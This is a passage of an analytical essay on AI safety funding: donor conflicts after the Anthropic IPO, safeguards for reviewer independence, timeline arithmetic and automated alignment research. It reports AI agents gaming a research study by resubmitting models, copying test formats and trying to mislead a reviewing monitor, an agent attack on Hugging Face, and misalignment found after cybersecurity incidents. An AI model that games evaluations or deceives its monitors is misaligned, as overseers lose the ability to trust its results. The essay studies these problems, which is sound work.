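New donors will correct those blind spots only if they choose grants themselves. But Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) it wrote that it was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. If the new donors give through Coefficient, the same staff will still choose the grants.

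Resolution started with Coefficient as its only funder. When it announced the grant, Resolution said that the OpenAI Foundation and people enriched by Anthropic's stock market listing might soon bring an enormous influx of philanthropic money. Their support would make the institute less dependent on one donor but tie more of its income to the value of AI companies.

### Money that depends on share prices

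Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated the size of this influx in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that if both companies listed in 2026 and the donors spent 10 percent of these assets a year, they would give away about $40 billion annually. That figure covers every cause, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient. If alignment research received 1 percent, it would get about $400 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

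Only Anthropic has gone public so far. It sold shares at $83 each before trading began on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. At $83 a share, the equity they promised is worth $112 billion. The promise is voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

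Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at about $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The fall cut the paper value of the founders' promise by about $19 billion, more than fifty times what Coefficient committed to AI safety in all of 2025. Five days later the shares had fallen below $83, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

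The donors can't sell most of their shares yet. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the co-founders up to a year, although employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Large gifts from employees are therefore unlikely before the spring of 2027. A research group that hires now expecting this money would take the same risk as groups that relied on promises from FTX, even though Anthropic's wealth comes from a legitimate business.

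OpenAI is still private and may list in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, already held interests worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

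The foundation has since begun to give more. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported in March that it had promised $1 billion in grants over the next year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It therefore seems to be keeping its one-year promise. But Berger's projection assumes that it spends 10 percent of its assets a year, which would be nearly $17 billion.

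Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's AI resilience programme, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). If the programme paid for research that led OpenAI to delay a model, and the delay cut the company's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. The foundation might still fund such research, and because its board controls the company, it could act on a warning more directly than any outside donor. But it has far more to lose from bad news about OpenAI than a donor who owns no shares.

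### What Moskovitz and Tuna did with their Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India reports that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and that it was worth an estimated $500 million that November. Tuna said they wanted to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

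The transfer means that the couple can't get richer from those shares, but they still have more to donate if the shares rise in price. The effect was small at the time, because the stake was equivalent to just over 2 percent of the about $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation. Even if the stake has tripled since, it probably gives them little reason to protect Anthropic. Coefficient would have a much more serious conflict if Anthropic's founders and employees became its main donors. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

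Coefficient also invests in companies that do safety work. It will now give any equity it receives from AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient wants to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent, and the foundation, which buys mosquito nets, has no say in that work.

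This arrangement is clever but may have a gap. Coefficient has funded the malaria charity for 15 years. If the shares become very valuable and Coefficient therefore gives the charity less of its own money, Coefficient will have benefited from them after all. It could avoid this by ignoring the shares' value when it decides its malaria grants.

### Who pays the reviewers

The conflict is most serious for organisations that review AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic published a safety policy that recommends outside review and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Transformer, he noted that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations"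 for potential reviewers.

An organisation that reviews AI models can depend on Anthropic's share price without owning any shares, if its donors own them. If a reviewer gets half its budget from Anthropic employees and finds a serious fault in a new Anthropic model, publishing the finding may anger those donors. If the share price then falls, they will also have less to give. The reviewer's staff can notice this without anyone threatening them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a derivative of their valuations. A crash in AI shares could leave reviewers short of money just as the companies were cutting their own safety teams.

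Donors may also prefer critics who want to improve the company over those who want it to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is weak evidence, because rejected applicants often suspect the funder's motives and Coefficient may think her campaign is less effective than its other grants. But outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and a reviewer's work is much less useful if people don't trust its funder.

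The bias could also work against a competitor. Redwood Research helped investigate the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents, and Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI's supporters could complain that Redwood's main donors had an interest in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's findings, and OpenAI itself invited the group to take part. But the complaint would be harder to dismiss if most of the money came from Anthropic's staff.

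Berger thinks philanthropy should pay for this work because the alternatives are worse. He told Smith that organisations like Redwood wouldn't exist without donors, that government institutes have found it hard to keep their staff, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. If reviewers refused all money from people who got rich through AI, many might have to close. Employees also have differing views, and some may choose to fund their employer's critics. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, but that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve an industry they know well.

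How much a funder's influence matters depends on whether other people can check the work. If Anthropic's employees pay a mathematician to prove a theorem about training, other mathematicians can find mistakes in the proof regardless of who paid. But a judgement that an unreleased model is safe enough depends on confidential evidence, so outsiders mostly have to trust the reviewer. It is therefore reasonable to have strict rules on money for reviewers and much looser ones for theorists.

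### Safeguards and their weak points

The most direct safeguard is to refuse money from AI companies. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, doesn't accept donations from these companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told the publication Transformer that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

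Refusing a donor's money is less effective if it can arrive through an intermediary. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no donations from companies that build the most advanced AI or from their employees. But Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so if Anthropic employees give heavily to Coefficient, their money could help pay for journalism about Anthropic. To prevent this, a policy would also have to cover donations through intermediaries.

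An organisation can also spread the risk by having several funders. FAR.AI names five principal supporters behind its $30 million but doesn't say how much each gave. If each gave $6 million, FAR.AI could survive losing any one of them, but if one gave $26 million, it would be almost as dependent as an organisation with a single donor. Funders may also all withdraw at once if they rely on the same advisers or hold their wealth in the same shares.

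A cap on any one donor's share is a more precise way to keep funders at a distance. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew, says that Coefficient and Good Ventures may pay for no more than 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The cap does not apply to the money GiveWell directs to charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in July 2026. Without that money, GiveWell could still pay its staff but would have far less to direct to charities.

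Alignment organisations could hardly adopt the same cap now. Manifund estimates that donors other than Coefficient will supply about 46 percent of the field's philanthropic money in 2026. If those donors gave no more than that and Coefficient could provide only a fifth of any recipient's budget, the field would be more independent, but its donations would total at most 46 ÷ 0.8, or about 58 percent of the estimated amount.

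An institute with an endowment can live on its investments and never has to ask for a renewal. But to spend $50 million a year by drawing 5 percent from its endowment, it would need $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to the whole field in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation already has the assets, but they are mainly in one company. An alignment institute that received Anthropic shares would have the same problem until it sold them. An endowment also doesn't protect researchers from the institute's own managers. Janelia's parent is rich enough to ignore outside donors, but Janelia's managers could still close its rodent laboratories.

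Long core grants are more realistic. With $36 million from Coefficient, Redwood could presumably risk offending OpenAI. But such a grant protects a grantee more from the company than from the funder, especially in the grant's last year. A funder could promise to decide on renewal well before the money runs out, and to pay for an orderly closure if it decides not to renew.

A separate selection panel can keep a company from deciding who gets its money. OpenAI says its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) gift to the Alignment Project doesn't influence how the programme chooses projects. This is probably mostly true, because the money went towards projects that experts had already vetted. But the programme's funders could also score proposals themselves, and a company can always decline to give again. OpenAI's gift was a fifth of the total and enough for about 12 grants of average size, so the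 people running a future round would know how much they could lose.

OpenAI also convened an advisory board for its nonprofit in 2025, while it was negotiating with regulators over the company's structure. The board, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, recommended much more money for the nonprofit and extensive consultation with communities affected by AI. WTOP News reports that the board was temporary and its advice nonbinding. Some of the nonprofit's later grants fit the advice. *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, which can use any company's AI tools or none. But the recipients don't review OpenAI's models. An advisory board would be a better safeguard for alignment research if it could publish its disagreements with the funder and the funder couldn't dismiss its members.

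Regranting puts another decision-maker between the donor and the researcher, as when FAR.AI passed on money from Open Philanthropy. This may give researchers whose views the donor dislikes a better chance of funding. But the regranter needs its own grant renewed, so it has a reason to avoid choices that would embarrass the donor. It would be freer to take risks if the donor agreed not to consider individual regrants when deciding on renewal.

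Finally, researchers can insist on a right to publish unwelcome results. Apollo has this right in its work with OpenAI, except for confidential information, but the two may disagree about what counts as confidential. An independent referee could settle such disputes. Even an unrestricted right to publish wouldn't help if researchers never started a study because they expected the funder to dislike it. A funder that wanted such studies could set aside part of its budget for people who think its other grants are a mistake, and let someone else choose the recipients.

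## How short timelines and automated research change the choice

A funder that pays for research it may dislike still has to decide how long it can wait for results. That depends on when it expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a huge scale, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress.

### How long a project can take

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and an even chance of arriving within m years. A project that takes T years then finishes first with probability

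2^(−T/m)

With m = 4, a two-year project has a 71 percent chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has an 18 percent chance. If research is useless once the AI has arrived, the ten-year project has to be worth four times as much as the two-year one to be the better choice. With m = 24, it has to be worth only 1.26 times as much.

These figures are only an illustration. The yearly chance probably isn't constant, and a ten-year programme usually produces something useful before it ends. But serious forecasters disagree by more than the difference between 4 and 24.

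Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) near the late end of the range of forecasts. In its survey from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely.

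The panel may be too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

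At the short end of the forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

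In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam replies that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts assume. At OpenAI, the length of work AI completed also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. However, he has little data from Anthropic, the company that METR's estimate covers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not.

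In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI. He also reports that earlier in the year Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at almost every mental task. The table applies the formula to all four forecasts, although they are about different kinds of AI.

| Median wait | Forecast it roughly matches | Two-year project finishes first | Ten-year project finishes first | How many times as much the longer project must be worth |
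|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Lifland and colleagues | 25% | 0.1% | 256 |
| 4 years | Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | 71% | 18% | 4 |
| 12 years | Ord | 89% | 56% | 1.59 |
| 24 years | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 94% | 75% | 1.26 |

### Why funders are in a hurry

The formula also gives the effect of a slow decision. If a funder takes six months longer to approve a project, the project's chance of finishing in time falls by about 8 percent with m = 4, but by only 1.4 percent with m = 24. A funder that expects a four-year wait should therefore accept somewhat worse decisions if they are faster. A funder that expects a 24-year wait should usually take the extra six months if they would improve its choices by more than a percent or two.

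Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking by shortening investigations and approvals and dropping steps that delayed grants it was clearly going to make. Most of its grants above $20 million for work on AI and other catastrophic risks date from 2026. The head of that work says his timelines have shortened because of rapid progress, AI systems that write software by themselves, and AI companies' growing revenue.

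In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Coefficient's other AI teams cover particular subjects and hedge across timelines. Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind to find and pay founders of new safety organisations, and it hopes to recruit some of them from AI companies. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if timelines turned out to be long.

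Its other reason for spending now is that more donors may be coming. An organisation that has already hired managers and engineers could use their money quickly, whereas a new one might need a year or two.

In an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Cari Tuna regretted that her organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 and then waited for more research while lead was harming children. The comparison with alignment is imperfect, because a funder of alignment research who waits may learn which approaches work but may also have no time left to try them.

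### The case for hedging

Few funders can be sure which row of the table applies to them. If a funder gives equal weight to the first and last rows, the two-year project finishes before AI arrives 60 percent of the time and the ten-year project 38 percent. The longer project then has to be worth only about 1.6 times as much, which is far closer to 1.26 than to 256. Neither project is likely to finish if AI arrives next year, so the comparison depends mostly on what happens if there is more time.

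Ord makes this case for the field as a whole. His 80 percent range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. He gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after considering them. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may be doing too little work that takes five years or more, such as training students or founding a new field.

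One reply is that success matters more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger may be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors describe as rough, accepts part of this. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves the most if AI is two to ten years away. It argues that researchers who can start now should focus on the shorter end of that range, and donors on the longer end. In a year or two there would be too few people and projects to spend tens of billions of dollars on, but later a donor might be able to pay for AI systems that do research as well as people and are still under human control.

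This is a reason for donors to keep some money back, even though Coefficient is right that organisations need money early to grow. A research group can also switch from urgent work to slower work more easily than the reverse, because a group that discovers it has more time can use that time to change its plans. Zvi advises against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing dramatic happens that year.

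### More research in less time

Automation raises an alignment project's chance of finishing in time only if it speeds up alignment research more than AI development. If AI systems let researchers finish a ten-year project in four years and m stays at 4, the project's chance rises from 18 to 50 percent. But the same systems also speed up AI development. If both went twice as fast, T and m would both halve and the chance would stay at 18 percent.

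Resolution is betting that theory can bring this about. AI systems can run experiments and prove clearly stated theorems, but Resolution's founders don't think these systems are as good as the best people at choosing which experiments and theorems matter. An institute that produces thousands of results needs a way to discard the bad ones. The founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. Theory and experiment can each expose false progress that the other missed if researchers go back and forth between them.

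Suppose one in a hundred of the ideas an AI system produces is sound, and an experiment passes 90 percent of sound ideas and 10 percent of the rest. Only about 8 percent of the ideas that pass will be sound. Adding an equally accurate theoretical check raises that share to 45 percent if its errors are independent of the experiment's. A check with the same errors as the experiment adds nothing.

A recent result in mathematics shows how strong a check a proof can be. On 20 November Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that it ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November. Nobody could have read a proof that long, but a computer could check every step. The institute that offers a $1 million prize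 for a proof has not yet recognised it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

Lean can check only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, and nobody has stated the aim of alignment as precisely as Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Resolution's founders point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, so even with automated proofs, people could still have to do the hardest part of alignment themselves.

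### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence on automated alignment research so far concerns failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and making up facts.

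Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. Another copy of Claude checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. The agents could not use test questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

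The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For instance, a model that improved from 40 to 70 percent on a test would have closed half the gap. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

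Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods, covering seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human proposals 20 percent. But Anthropic says the best agent method on deception was only 20 percent better than the best human one, so weak human proposals account for much of the difference in averages. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

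An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding chips, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but people had chosen the failures, built the tests and written the research that the agents read. In a single trial on flattery, agents that couldn't read the survey did noticeably worse, and so did agents that couldn't see each other's results.

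The agents also tended to favour familiar approaches. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published technique. When the researchers accepted only unusual ideas, the winning method did much better than before in a simulated conversation test of power-seeking, but worse on flattery.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, it was optimising the same ten measures the researchers used to judge it, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other problems.

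A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In the others, agents had copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as best. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they were doing.

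Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks, and agents can't work on a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the researchers later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to failures that people already understand well.

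### Errors that nobody notices

Other parts of alignment research are much harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Its authors worked at UK AISI, and two of them, Pfau and Irving, later founded Resolution.

They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding what a test on today's models implies about a later model, or combining many results into a single judgement. Suppose ten papers each report a test that would miss a scheming model 30 percent of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and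 all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5 percent. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those people overlook. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. They may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file in a way that lets the model under test tell it is being tested. They can also produce more research than anyone has time to read. Later experiments may reveal the errors only after a dangerous system has been released.

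This argument is mainly theoretical, and nobody has measured how often reviewers would miss such errors. There is some evidence, however, that safety assessments can miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. The case doesn't show that automated research was to blame.

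The papers by Chen and colleagues and by Bowkis and colleagues are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automating research on the others was dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments that funders could pay for now. For instance, one team could hide errors in a collection of AI-written papers, and another could try to find them with AI's help.

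### Who gains from automation

Research budgets will probably shift from salaries to computing. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $300,000 for 2,000 hours, and the same money would keep eight agents working day and night for a year, not counting the cost of chips. Coefficient is already encouraging its grantees to ask for more computing money, although it also wants them to pay people more. Companies have an advantage because they own both the models and the computers, and a large institute can raise more money than a small one. But the change also helps researchers who choose their own problems, if solutions to those problems are cheap to test. A $40,000 grant would cover the model use for about forty runs like those on Chen's small models, and Anthropic has published the software.

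Strict security will also matter more, because the newest models will be research tools as well as things to study. A group without access to them may have to use AI researchers that are slower or less able than a company's. This helps companies most, followed by large institutes and governments that can afford good security. It disadvantages people working alone and grant programmes that fund dozens of small university groups, unless the funder can arrange access for all of them. The disadvantage may be smaller for some work, since Sonnet 5 was useful in work on a model stronger than itself.

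Good judgement about the results may be the hardest thing to fund. A specialist who spent one hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the Anthropic study would need about 40 working weeks to read them all. Funders are also producing more for people to check. Coefficient Giving uses AI to start grant investigations, but an investigator still has to review what the AI writes.

This shortage strengthens the case for funders setting agendas, provided they have experts who can turn a vague worry into a problem with a trustworthy test. Agents can then do much of the remaining work. The shortage also strengthens Resolution's argument for bringing senior theorists together, though less so if they all share the same assumptions. Companies can see whether a fix works in real use, but they have a financial interest in believing it does. Where nobody can yet write a test, a researcher with an unusual idea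 may be more valuable than before, because agents mostly improve on published work.

Training more people to judge results may take too long. If training takes five years, a newcomer has a 42 percent chance of finishing in time with m = 4 and an 87 percent chance with m = 24. A funder who expects a short wait will do better by freeing experienced researchers from other duties so that they can check results now.
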